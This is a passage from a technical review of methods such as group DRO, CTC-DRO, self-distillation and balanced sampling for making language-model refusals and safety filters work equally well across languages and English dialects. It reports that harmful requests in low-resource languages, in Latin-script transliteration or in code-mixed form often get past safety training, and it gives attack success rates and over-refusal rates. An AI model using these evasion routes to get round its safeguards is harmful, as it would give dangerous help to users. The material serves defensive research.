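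The result for Javanese depends on the benchmark. On harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate in Javanese fell from 18.0 to 16.6 percent, while Swahili stayed at about 97 percent. The six standard preference-optimization methods that Qin and colleagues tried produced a similar pattern on MultiJail. Each lowered the average by 1 to 3 points, raised the rate in Javanese by 1 to 7 points and left Swahili at 94 to 96 percent.

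Group DRO on the same data could not have corrected this, because it had no Swahili or Javanese prompts to upweight. Bengali had the highest initial attack success rate of the four training languages, at 22.2 percent. If the training losses followed the same order, group DRO would have given Bengali extra weight, although ordinary fine-tuning lowered its rate to 8.9 percent without the extra weight.

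### Using English reasoning to teach other languages

Qin and colleagues proposed a method that needs translated prompts but no written refusals. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the prompt in, say, Bengali. The teacher also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The teacher is more likely to refuse, because the model's safety training works better in English. The student then learns to produce the teacher's answer from the Bengali prompt alone.

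Write $x$ for the prompt, $x_{\text{en}}$ for its English version, $c$ for the instruction and $y$ for a response of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words). Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(p_S(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,\,x_{\text{en}},\,c,\,y_{<t})\Bigr)\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the next token, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. Only the student's parameters change. In the on-policy variant the student writes the responses used for training, and in the off-policy variant the teacher writes them.

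The weight $w_t$ is the product of two numbers, rescaled to average 1 over the response. The first is close to 1 when the teacher is confident about the next token. The second is 1 minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If the first number is 0.9, the product is 0.81 when the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, and 0.045 when the student gives it 0.95. Training therefore concentrates on tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees, such as the opening words of a refusal.

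The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail. Bengali was in the training data, and Swahili and Javanese were not.

| Model and training | Average, ten languages | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, before training | 21.7% | 22.2% | 94.9% | 19.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17.1% | 8.9% | 96.2% | 35.9% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 9.9% | 4.8% | 63.8% | 17.5% |
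| Self-distillation, on-policy | 10.0% | 3.8% | 67.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 21.2% | 14.0% | 69.5% | 39.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% | 6.4% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 2.9% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 11.1% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

On Llama-3-8B, the on-policy variant lowered the rate in Swahili from 69.5 to 4.1 percent without any Swahili training data. Most of the improvement came from the teacher. The average was still only 3.3 percent without the token weights. It was 7.0 percent with the English prompt but no instruction to reason, and 8.0 percent with the instruction but no English prompt.

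Supervised fine-tuning also badly damaged Llama-3-8B, so it is a weak baseline. The model's accuracy on MMMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, fell from 48.2 to 17.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning but stayed at 48.2 percent after on-policy self-distillation. The main results do not include a test of over-refusal, so self-distillation may also have made the models decline more harmless prompts.

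Self-distillation transfers safe behavior from one group to others, but it averages the loss over the training languages and gives no extra weight to those where the model does badly, so it is not a worst-group objective. It also requires a model that already refuses reliably in English or another well-covered language. When Qin and colleagues used Chinese instead of English as the teacher's language for Qwen-3-8B, the average attack success rate was about 1 to 2 points higher.

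Worst-group objectives appear to be rare in research on safety across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of safety in languages with little training data. The training methods it describes add local data, transfer safe behavior from another language or edit the model's parameters. None of them minimizes the loss in the language where it is highest.

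### Invalid answers counted as failures

Qwen-3-8B still had an attack success rate of 63.8 percent in Swahili after off-policy self-distillation, but most of the counted failures were invalid answers (57.1 percent of all responses) rather than unsafe ones (6.7 percent). The model often reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a usable answer in Swahili. Qin and colleagues report that invalid answers were negligible for the other languages and for models outside the Qwen series.

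The paper's main text gives this breakdown only for the off-policy variant, so it is unclear how many of the original model's Swahili answers were unsafe. It is also unclear whether training mainly reduced dangerous help or improved the model's Swahili.

Researchers do not agree on how to count incoherent answers. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) excludes them, then counts every remaining response that is not a refusal as a failure. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) warns instead that an evaluator can mistake a broken answer for a safe one. It uses the term "incidental non-assistance" for cases where the model fails to help only because its answer is incomplete, garbled or off the point.

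The choice matters a great deal for the off-policy Qwen model.

| How failures are counted | Failure rate in Swahili |
|---|---|
| Unsafe and invalid answers, as a share of all answers | 63.8% |
| Unsafe answers, as a share of valid answers | 15.6% |
| Unsafe answers, as a share of all answers | 6.7% |

In Javanese, where invalid answers were negligible, the rate was about 17.5 percent by any of these methods. Swahili is therefore the worst language only if invalid answers count as failures. Otherwise, a worst-group objective based on these rates would focus on Javanese.

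The share of unsafe answers is the most relevant figure for preventing harm. But a developer who tracked only that figure could reduce it by making the model incoherent, which would leave Swahili speakers with a useless product. It is safer to report refusals, unsafe answers and invalid answers separately in each language.

### When a group's loss cannot fall

Group DRO also has trouble with languages the model cannot write. The model may keep giving the target refusals a low probability, and so a high loss, however much weight they receive. Even a fluent model would have some loss, because there are many reasonable ways to word a refusal.

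The table below gives invented losses for three languages. The third column is the lowest loss that training could achieve, and the last is the difference.

| Language | Current loss | Lowest achievable loss | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bengali | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| English | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose group DRO starts with equal weights and uses a step size of 0.1. If the losses stay the same for 50 updates, the weights become proportional to $e^{10}$ for Swahili, $e^{5}$ for Bengali and $e^{2.5}$ for English. After rescaling, Swahili has 99.3 percent of the weight, Bengali 0.7 percent and English less than 0.1 percent, so nearly all the training goes to Swahili, the only language on which the model cannot improve.

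This problem lies in the objective, so a better optimizer would not solve it. The worst-group loss is 2.0 whether Bengali's loss is 1.0 or 0.2, so reducing Bengali's loss does not improve the objective.

### Subtracting a reference loss

One remedy is to estimate how low each group's loss could go and minimize the largest excess over that estimate:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \bigl[L_g(\theta)-R_g\bigr],$$

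where $R_g$ is the reference loss for group $g$. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, where some topics are inherently harder to predict than others. The formula resembles the one for tolerable failure rates in harm categories, but $R_g$ is an estimate of what is possible instead of a policy decision.

If each language's reference is its lowest achievable loss, the excess losses are 0.8 for Bengali, 0.4 for English and 0 for Swahili. After fifty updates with the same step size, Bengali would have 87 percent of the weight, English 12 percent and Swahili 2 percent.

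The right reference is hard to find. A developer could train a separate model for each language and use its loss, but a model trained on too little Swahili would have a high loss even if a better one could do well. Subtracting that loss would discount a failure that training could fix. For example, a reference based on Qwen-3-8B's original 94.9 percent attack success rate in Swahili would have left almost no room for improvement, yet self-distillation lowered the rate by 31 points.

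Direct preference optimization already compares the model with a reference, a frozen copy of itself. The two are identical at the start of training, so every log ratio in the loss is zero and the loss on every pair of responses is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$. A language in which the model answers 95 percent of harmful prompts therefore starts with the same loss as one in which it answers 5 percent. Group DRO would initially weight them equally, and later give more weight to languages where the model learns the preferences slowly, which may not be the languages with the most unsafe answers.

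### CTC-DRO

In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) changed how group weights grow so that they did not have to estimate a reference loss. They worked on speech recognition and used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the ways to match the recording to the correct transcript.

This loss is usually higher for long recordings, even when the model makes few mistakes. In the experiments, Spanish had many long recordings and group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was one of the languages the models transcribed best. The loss also varied with the sounds and spelling of each language.

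CTC-DRO makes two changes. Each batch contains recordings from one language with a fixed total duration, about 50 seconds, and the algorithm adds up the losses instead of averaging them. The group weights then follow a new rule,

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\exp\!\left(\eta\,\dfrac{L_g}{q_g+\alpha}\right)}{\sum_{h} q_h\exp\!\left(\eta\,\dfrac{L_h}{q_h+\alpha}\right)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Dividing by $q_g+\alpha$ slows the growth of a weight that is already large. With a very large $\alpha$ the division has the same effect on every group, and the rule becomes ordinary group DRO.

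If the losses stay fixed, the weights settle where $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, as long as this leaves every weight positive. With the three losses in the earlier example and $\alpha=0.1$, the weights settle at 0.64 for Swahili, 0.27 for Bengali and 0.09 for English. Bengali and English still influence training, but Swahili has most of the weight because the rule treats a loss that is impossible to reduce the same as one that is hard to reduce.

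Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on two pretrained speech models, XLS-R and MMS. They chose five sets of six languages at random, with a mix of high and low error rates, and gave each language an hour of training data. They then repeated two of the sets with more data, for a total of 14 experiments across the two models. They measured the character error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra characters and can exceed 100 percent.

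Ordinary group DRO raised the error rate of the worst language in seven of the 14 experiments and the average error rate in all of them. In one case, the worst language's error rate rose from 66.9 to 105.4 percent. It helped the worst language in other experiments, for example lowering the error rate in Japanese from 90.0 to 62.2 percent with MMS. CTC-DRO lowered the error rate of the worst language in every experiment and the average in 13. Its largest relative improvement for the worst language was 47.1 percent, in Cantonese, where the error rate fell from 97.2 to 51.4 percent.

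The new weighting rule had a larger effect than the matched batches. On the set that included Japanese, the worst error rate for XLS-R was 71.5 percent with both changes, 115.2 percent without the matched batches and 194.2 percent without the new rule. Under group DRO, one language held almost all the weight for long periods. In a separate experiment with 18 languages and equal amounts of data, the worst language improved less, by about 9 percent.

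The rule does not depend on speech, so developers could try it on refusals. They would again need to account for length, because tokenizers often split words in less common languages into more tokens, which would raise a loss summed over tokens even for equivalent refusals. Averaging over tokens would remove part of the difference, but not the part that comes from the model being worse at the language. The rule's success would also depend on whether training can lower the loss in the languages where it is highest.

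### Differences within a language

A language can also contain groups of prompts with very different failure rates. Ifebi and colleagues translated 385 harmful English prompts into 17 languages and paired each with a harmless prompt of similar structure. They divided the languages into four tiers by how much training text is available, and tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without training them further.

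With ordinary translations, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate was about 8 percent in the highest tier and more than 70 percent in the lowest two. It reached 100 percent in Yoruba and 98 percent in Scottish Gaelic. But the tiers are a poor substitute for individual languages. Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate in Swahili, which is in the third tier, was 96 percent, compared with an average of about 55 percent in the fourth.

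The script mattered even more in some languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 15 percent of harmful Hindi prompts when they were ordinary translations, 48 percent when they were translated to Hindi, back to English and to Hindi again, and 99 percent when they were written in Latin letters. If 5 percent of the Hindi prompts in a training set were in Latin letters and the rest were ordinary translations, the overall failure rate for Hindi would be 19 percent. Group DRO by language would then treat Hindi as a moderately difficult group, even though the model almost never refuses the prompts in Latin letters.

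These figures may overstate how much harmful help the model gave. If a model misread Hindi in Latin letters and wrote a coherent answer about something else, that answer would also count as a failure because it was not a refusal. The results are also odd for languages already written in Latin letters, such as Scottish Gaelic. Converting it to Latin script should change very little, yet Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate fell from 90 percent to zero. The conversion may have altered the prompts in some other way.

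Mixed-language prompts do not clearly belong to any one language group. Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that made each request harmful and left the rest in English. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 82 percent of the prompts when those words were in Yoruba and on 85 percent when they were in Zulu. A language detector would probably label many of these prompts as English, and they would then be a small part of a group with a low average loss.

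People in many African communities ordinarily mix languages when they communicate, as Lemofouet and colleagues point out, so a mixed-language prompt is not necessarily an attempt to evade safety training. A developer could therefore create separate groups for mixed-language prompts and for prompts in unusual scripts. Varieties within one language, such as African American English, raise similar problems.

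### Recognizing harm without refusing

Whether worst-language training would work also depends on why the model fails. It may not detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and still answer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines the internals of three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to find the cause. Across the models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9 percent in ten high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones.

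They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The difference is a direction associated with harmfulness. Removing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far less often, so it helps cause refusals.

A direction computed only from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, including Yoruba, but harmful prompts in those languages scored lower along it. Suppose a model refuses when the score is above 5. Harmful prompts might average 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, and harmless prompts 1 in English and −1 in Swahili. The score would still separate the two kinds of prompt in Swahili, but the model would answer most of the harmful ones.

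Ifebi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their middle tiers, but not in Yoruba and Zulu, where harmful and harmless prompts were almost indistinguishable in the models' later layers. The two studies may disagree because they used different tests. Ifebi and colleagues used harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones in structure and length, which removes many incidental clues. Aziz and colleagues used unmatched sets of prompts and took their measurements at the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect on refusals.

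If the models detect harm but their threshold for refusal is too high, a few examples in each language might be enough to correct them. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language to help fit a classifier and set its threshold. Their method leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes the direction otherwise. The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

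Examples in the target language were essential for Llama-3.1-8B. Its gap fell from 26.6 to 19.0 points when the method used only high-resource languages, and rose to 41.5 with the 64 additional examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier had correctly flagged about two thirds of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, so a better threshold would not have helped with those.

The same experiments show why harmless prompts need their own groups. Before the intervention, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba, the highest rate among the six low-resource languages. But it also refused 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two. A developer who looked only at harmful prompts would have ranked Yoruba as the safest of the six.

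The language with the lowest refusal rate on harmful prompts also differed between models. It was Amharic for Qwen2.5-7B (4.4 percent) and Llama-3.1-8B (9.8 percent), and Burmese for Gemma-2-9B (54.9 percent). Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2 percent of harmful Swahili prompts, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9 percent. Developers therefore cannot rely on a list of difficult languages compiled from another model.

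### Audits of African and South Asian languages

Prompts translated from English miss harms that depend on local circumstances. Azime and colleagues built their test from scenarios about particular countries, and people from those countries checked that the scenarios were realistic. The test covers ten African languages and includes English versions of the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored several models from 0 to 100 on how well they handled safety and risk.

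| Model | African languages | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

The difference is small for the best recent model and very large for the kind of small open model that most of the training experiments use. Those experiments may therefore exaggerate the problem in the most capable systems. But the judge and the top-scoring model both come from OpenAI, so the judge could favor that model. The scores for African languages are also averages over ten languages, which can hide a low score in one of them.

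Language quality fell along with safety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 for language quality in English and 8.4 in African languages, and many of its failures were probably unusable answers. Fine-tuning small models on the new data increased the share of answers that were proper refusals or suggestions of a safer alternative, and reduced the share that were unusable. The fine-tuning did not use a worst-group objective.

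*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten older models on 500 prompts, 125 of them harmless, in each of 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated the prompts from English. The highest over-refusal rate was 61.6 percent, for Mistral-7B in Punjabi.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same safety label in all 12 languages only 12.8 percent of the time. This is a strict test. Even if each language independently matched the usual label 84 percent of the time, all 12 would match only about 12 percent of the time. Some disagreement also comes from the scoring. Clear refusals fit the definition of a safe answer but also have their own label, so they could receive either one, and the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.64).

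Published safety results are less detailed for the most capable models. Anthropic notes in its September 2026 system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. The card has a section on multilingual ability but none on how refusals vary by language. A model that answers general-knowledge questions well in a language may still refuse unreliably in it.

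## Dividing by dialect: data balance or a worst-group objective

A safety filter can also treat dialects of a single language differently. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) measured this for five English dialects, then retrained a filter to see what would reduce the difference. Their version of group DRO draws more examples from small groups and minimizes the worst group's loss instead of the mean. They also tested the sampling alone and found that adding the worst-group loss gave almost no further benefit.

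### Six versions of each request

The filters in the study read the description a user gives a text-to-image system and block harmful requests before the system draws anything. Kim and colleagues took 2,216 toxic prompts from an existing benchmark and had GPT-5.4 expand 2,400 captions of ordinary photographs into harmless prompts. GPT-5.4 then rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues kept only the toxic prompts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten in all five dialects, so each dialect has the same toxic requests.

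No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. To test whether the prompts kept their meaning, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English. An automated judge found the same content in 98.5 percent of the pairs. This is good evidence that the requests stayed the same, but not that speakers of these dialects would write them this way. The rewriting also changed the style of some prompts. The harmless originals are dense lists of photographic terms, and in one Chicano English version "indoor candid food portrait" became "inside the house".

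### Filters with opposite errors

Kim and colleagues tested three filters without retraining them: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table's top row gives the share of standard English prompts that each filter flagged, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, toxic | NSFW-T, harmless | LatentGuard, toxic | LatentGuard, harmless | OpenAI, toxic |
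|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% |
| African American | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 |
| Chicano | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Singaporean | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 |
| Indian | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 |

NSFW-T flagged 43.8 percent of harmless prompts in Chicano English, 28 percentage points more than in standard English. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but its detection rate for toxic prompts was 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English than in standard English, and 7.7 points lower in Bavarian than in standard German. The low detection rates in standard English may partly be due to the choice of prompts, since more than a third of the toxic prompts concern logos, cartoon characters or politics, which a general moderation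 tool may not cover.

A filter can have similar overall error rates in two dialects even when it makes different kinds of errors in each. In African American English, NSFW-T missed 11.9 percent of toxic prompts, compared with 28.4 percent in standard English, but it flagged 32.4 percent of harmless ones, about twice the 15.6 percent in standard English. Its overall error rate was therefore 22.5 percent in African American English and 21.7 percent in standard English. A developer who treated each dialect as a single group would see almost no difference between them. Grouping by dialect alone also failed in the 2021 experiment with tweets.

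Dialect can also matter outside the filter. Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety signal to the system's internal representation of the prompt. On harmless prompts, it made the picture depart from the request about 20 percent of the time in standard English and 40 to 50 percent in the dialects. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the drawing process instead, did so less than 1 percent of the time in every variety. The measure is coarse because it also counts changes in style or layout unrelated to censorship.

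### Dialect or unfamiliar text

A filter might react the same way to any unusual text, so Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard English prompts as a control. They used CLIP, a model that represents texts as vectors, to measure how far each dialect version was from its original. They then used an algorithm to find the rate of typos that moved the original equally far.

The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts. Typos matched to Chicano English lowered the share flagged by 0.1 points, while the dialect itself raised it by 28.2. The evidence that dialect itself matters is weaker for the other filters. Jamaican English lowered OpenAI's detection rate by 4.6 points, but equally distant typos lowered it by 2.8, so more than half of the drop may be a reaction to unfamiliar text in general. Typos also raised the share of harmless prompts that LatentGuard flagged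 by 2.5 to 5.2 points, a larger change than dialect caused in three of the five varieties.

The control is imperfect because typos can damage the words that a filter relies on. In one toxic prompt, misspelling "grotesque" and a few other words lowered NSFW-T's score from 0.77 to 0.13. Typos also leave a prompt's style unchanged, so NSFW-T may have reacted partly to the casual tone that GPT-5.4 gave its Chicano English, with phrases such as "and stuff", rather than to features of the dialect. Prompts written by native speakers would help separate the effects of tone and dialect.

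### Balanced sampling compared with group DRO

For the training test, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify prompts as toxic or harmless. They used 12 groups, one for each combination of the six varieties and two labels. They held out a tenth of the requests together with all their dialect versions, so no test prompt was a rewording of a training prompt. They kept the training set at about 4,150 prompts and varied only the share in standard English.

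They compared average-loss training on random batches with two methods that draw equally from all 12 groups. Group-balanced sampling minimizes the average loss and group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss, so any difference between these two comes from the objective. The table gives accuracy over ten random seeds, with the standard deviation for the worst group.

| Standard English in training | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
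|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Average loss | 95.0% | 68.2 ± 17.3% |
| 99.5% | Average loss | 97.7% | 84.6 ± 19.7% |
| 99.5% | Group-balanced sampling | 98.7% | 90.8 ± 16.6% |
| 99.5% | Group DRO | 98.7% | 91.5 ± 17.2% |
| 99.0% | Average loss | 99.95% | 99.5 ± 1.0% |
| 99.0% | Group-balanced sampling | 99.9% | 99.7 ± 0.4% |
| 99.0% | Group DRO | 99.99% | 99.9 ± 0.2% |
| One sixth | Average loss | 100.0% | 99.95 ± 0.1% |

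When the training data contained only standard English, nearly all the errors were harmless dialect prompts that the filter flagged as toxic. Average accuracy partly reflects these errors because the test set has equal numbers of prompts in each variety. If 90 percent of the test prompts had been in standard English, average accuracy would have been about 99.4 percent.

At 99.5 percent standard English, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 0.7 points higher than that of group-balanced sampling. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 7.6 points, so we cannot tell from this experiment which method is better. Detecting a true difference of five points would take nearly 200 seeds per method. Kim and colleagues credit balanced sampling with most of the improvement over average-loss training. That is plausible, but the 6.2-point gain is also smaller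 than its standard error of about 8.2 points.

The benefit of adding dialect prompts is much clearer. When 99.0 percent of the training set was standard English, average-loss training alone had a worst-group accuracy of 99.5 percent. The remaining one percent was about 42 dialect prompts, or roughly four for each combination of dialect and label. A few dozen prompts were enough on this task, although Kim and colleagues consider collecting balanced safety data for marginalized dialects practically infeasible.

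The task was unusually easy, however. With balanced data the filter made almost no errors, whereas NSFW-T misclassified more than a fifth of the same prompts in standard English. Kim and colleagues take the near-perfect accuracy as a sign that safe and unsafe concepts are easy to separate. The accuracy may also be high because the toxic and harmless prompts came from different sources. A classifier could learn that camera terms indicate a harmless prompt, and then flag dialect versions that lack them. A few dialect examples might correct this shortcut without teaching the classifier anything about harm. Kim and colleagues also found that OpenAI's filter missed toxic prompts, but the experiment did not test a remedy for this, because the retrained filter caught toxic prompts almost equally well in every variety.

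### Why the objective may add little

When 99.5 percent of the training prompts are in standard English, each dialect group has only about two. Balanced sampling gives every group a twelfth of the draws. If a pass has its usual length, that is about 1,040 per group over the three passes, so the model trains on each dialect prompt about 500 times. It has probably memorized these prompts long before training ends, so their loss is close to zero whichever objective the developer chose.

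The group weights also changed slowly. Kim and colleagues used a step size of 0.01, and three passes in batches of 16 make about 780 updates. If one group's loss stayed 0.1 above the others throughout, its weight would end up only

$$\exp(0.01\times 780\times 0.1)\approx 2.2$$

times as large as theirs. With a difference of 0.01, the ratio would be 1.08. Group DRO would then be almost the same as balanced sampling.

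Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization for the same reason. A large penalty on the parameters kept the network from fitting every training image, so the objective determined which groups lost accuracy. On CelebA, the penalized network correctly classified 40.4 percent of the worst group's training images under average-loss training and 93.4 percent under group DRO. On test images, the figures were 37.8 and 86.7 percent.

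The best form of regularization depends on the model. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, stopping training early helped, but a stronger penalty did not. Kim and colleagues used a mild penalty and a fixed three passes over the data, so group DRO might have done better on their task with stronger regularization.

### Weights that do not affect the final model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for some models the weights on training examples do not change the final result of training. Their proof covers any method that repeatedly assigns these weights and minimizes the weighted loss, as long as the weights settle at positive values. Average-loss training, balanced sampling and group DRO can all take this form.

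The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than training examples. It predicts $\theta\cdot x$ for an input $x$, and its loss is half the squared error. With weights $q_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, each update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

The weights affect how much of each input $x_i$ an update adds to the parameters, but the total change is always a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example, so every weighting that brings the training loss to zero leads to the same model.

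Suppose there are three parameters, all starting at zero, and two examples with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Both examples have a target of 1, and the learning rate is 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the predictions after five updates are about 1.00 and 0.41. With equal weights, both are 0.97. After 100 updates, all the predictions are within 0.0001 of 1, and both versions have parameters of almost $(1,1,0)$. The weights affected how quickly the model learned each example, so they would have mattered only if training had stopped early.

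Zhai and colleagues showed this with a linear model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, balanced weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They still did with a small penalty on the parameters, but not with a penalty 100 times as large, when the training loss stayed above zero.

They extended the result to very wide neural networks. For squared loss, if a penalized network's training loss falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The weights can therefore have much effect only if the penalty makes the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

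This theory assumes very long training and a fully connected network of nearly unlimited width, so it does not strictly apply to three passes of fine-tuning on DistilBERT. It may still explain Kim and colleagues' results. In the theory, the final model depends on its starting point and on which examples are in the training set. Adding about 20 dialect prompts changes the training set, while group DRO changes only how much each example is weighted.

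### Where balancing is enough

Balanced sampling is also a form of reweighting, so it should have the same weakness. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balanced sampling with group DRO and with subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of training settings per method and ran each combination five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

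| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

On CivilComments, whose toxicity task is the closest to a safety filter, both balancing methods scored about two points above group DRO, but the difference was not statistically significant. Group DRO had a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues had also found its largest advantage over balanced sampling.

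When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. The theory would suggest this, because subsampling changes which examples the model sees. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying it first, but it would be a poor choice with very small groups. In Kim and colleagues' test at 99.5 percent standard English, it would leave about 24 of the 4,150 training prompts.

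All these methods also needed group labels in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the methods that train with group labels.

### Where a worst-group objective can help

Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only about 7 percent of its training pairs contain the negation words that define half of the groups, so balanced sampling takes half of its draws from that 7 percent. Subsampling keeps less than 5 percent of the data. Group DRO can instead reduce a group's weight once the model does well on it, which is more useful when groups differ in difficulty as well as size. In Kim and colleagues' test, the dialect prompts seem to have been easy once the model had seen a few of them. Languages that a model can barely write are probably more like MultiNLI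 in this respect.

Mathematically, too, no fixed set of weights can always replace the worst-group objective. Suppose training could produce three models, with the following losses in two groups.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The worst-group objective selects model C. With a fixed weight of $q$ on group 1 and $1-q$ on group 2, A has a weighted loss of $1-q$, B has $q$ and C has 0.6. For every $q$, at least one of A and B has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so no fixed weight selects C. Sagawa and colleagues gave a similar counterexample for non-convex losses. For convex losses, some fixed weights do give a worst-group solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the worst-group problem.

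Delzer and Bender (2026) provide more recent evidence in favor of group DRO in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained image classifiers on data where a shortcut, such as the brightness of the background, nearly always indicated the right answer in at least one class. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each minority group. They then applied group DRO to the finished classifiers, using a penalty ten times as strong as Kim and colleagues'.

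Worst-group accuracy rose in eight of nine settings, including from 1.8 to 50.3 percent on synthetic images of squares and from 9.2 to 53.9 percent on tissue images where the hospital of origin mostly predicted the diagnosis. In the ninth, a smile-detection task, it fell from 7.3 to 4.8 percent. Group DRO also had higher worst-group accuracy than deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on a balanced set, in seven of the nine settings.

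This comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because group DRO retrained every layer on all the images, while deep feature reweighting usually had just 32 images and no penalty. Model selection was also unreliable because most validation sets had two images per minority group, so the measured accuracy there could only be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

In Delzer and Bender's tests, the method that most often had the highest average accuracy across groups adds training examples. It edits an image until the classifier changes its answer, then uses a second model to check whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. On the symmetric version of the squares task, this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for group DRO. However, the second model had been trained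 on balanced data, so it supplied information that group DRO did not have.

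## Dividing by inferred difficulty

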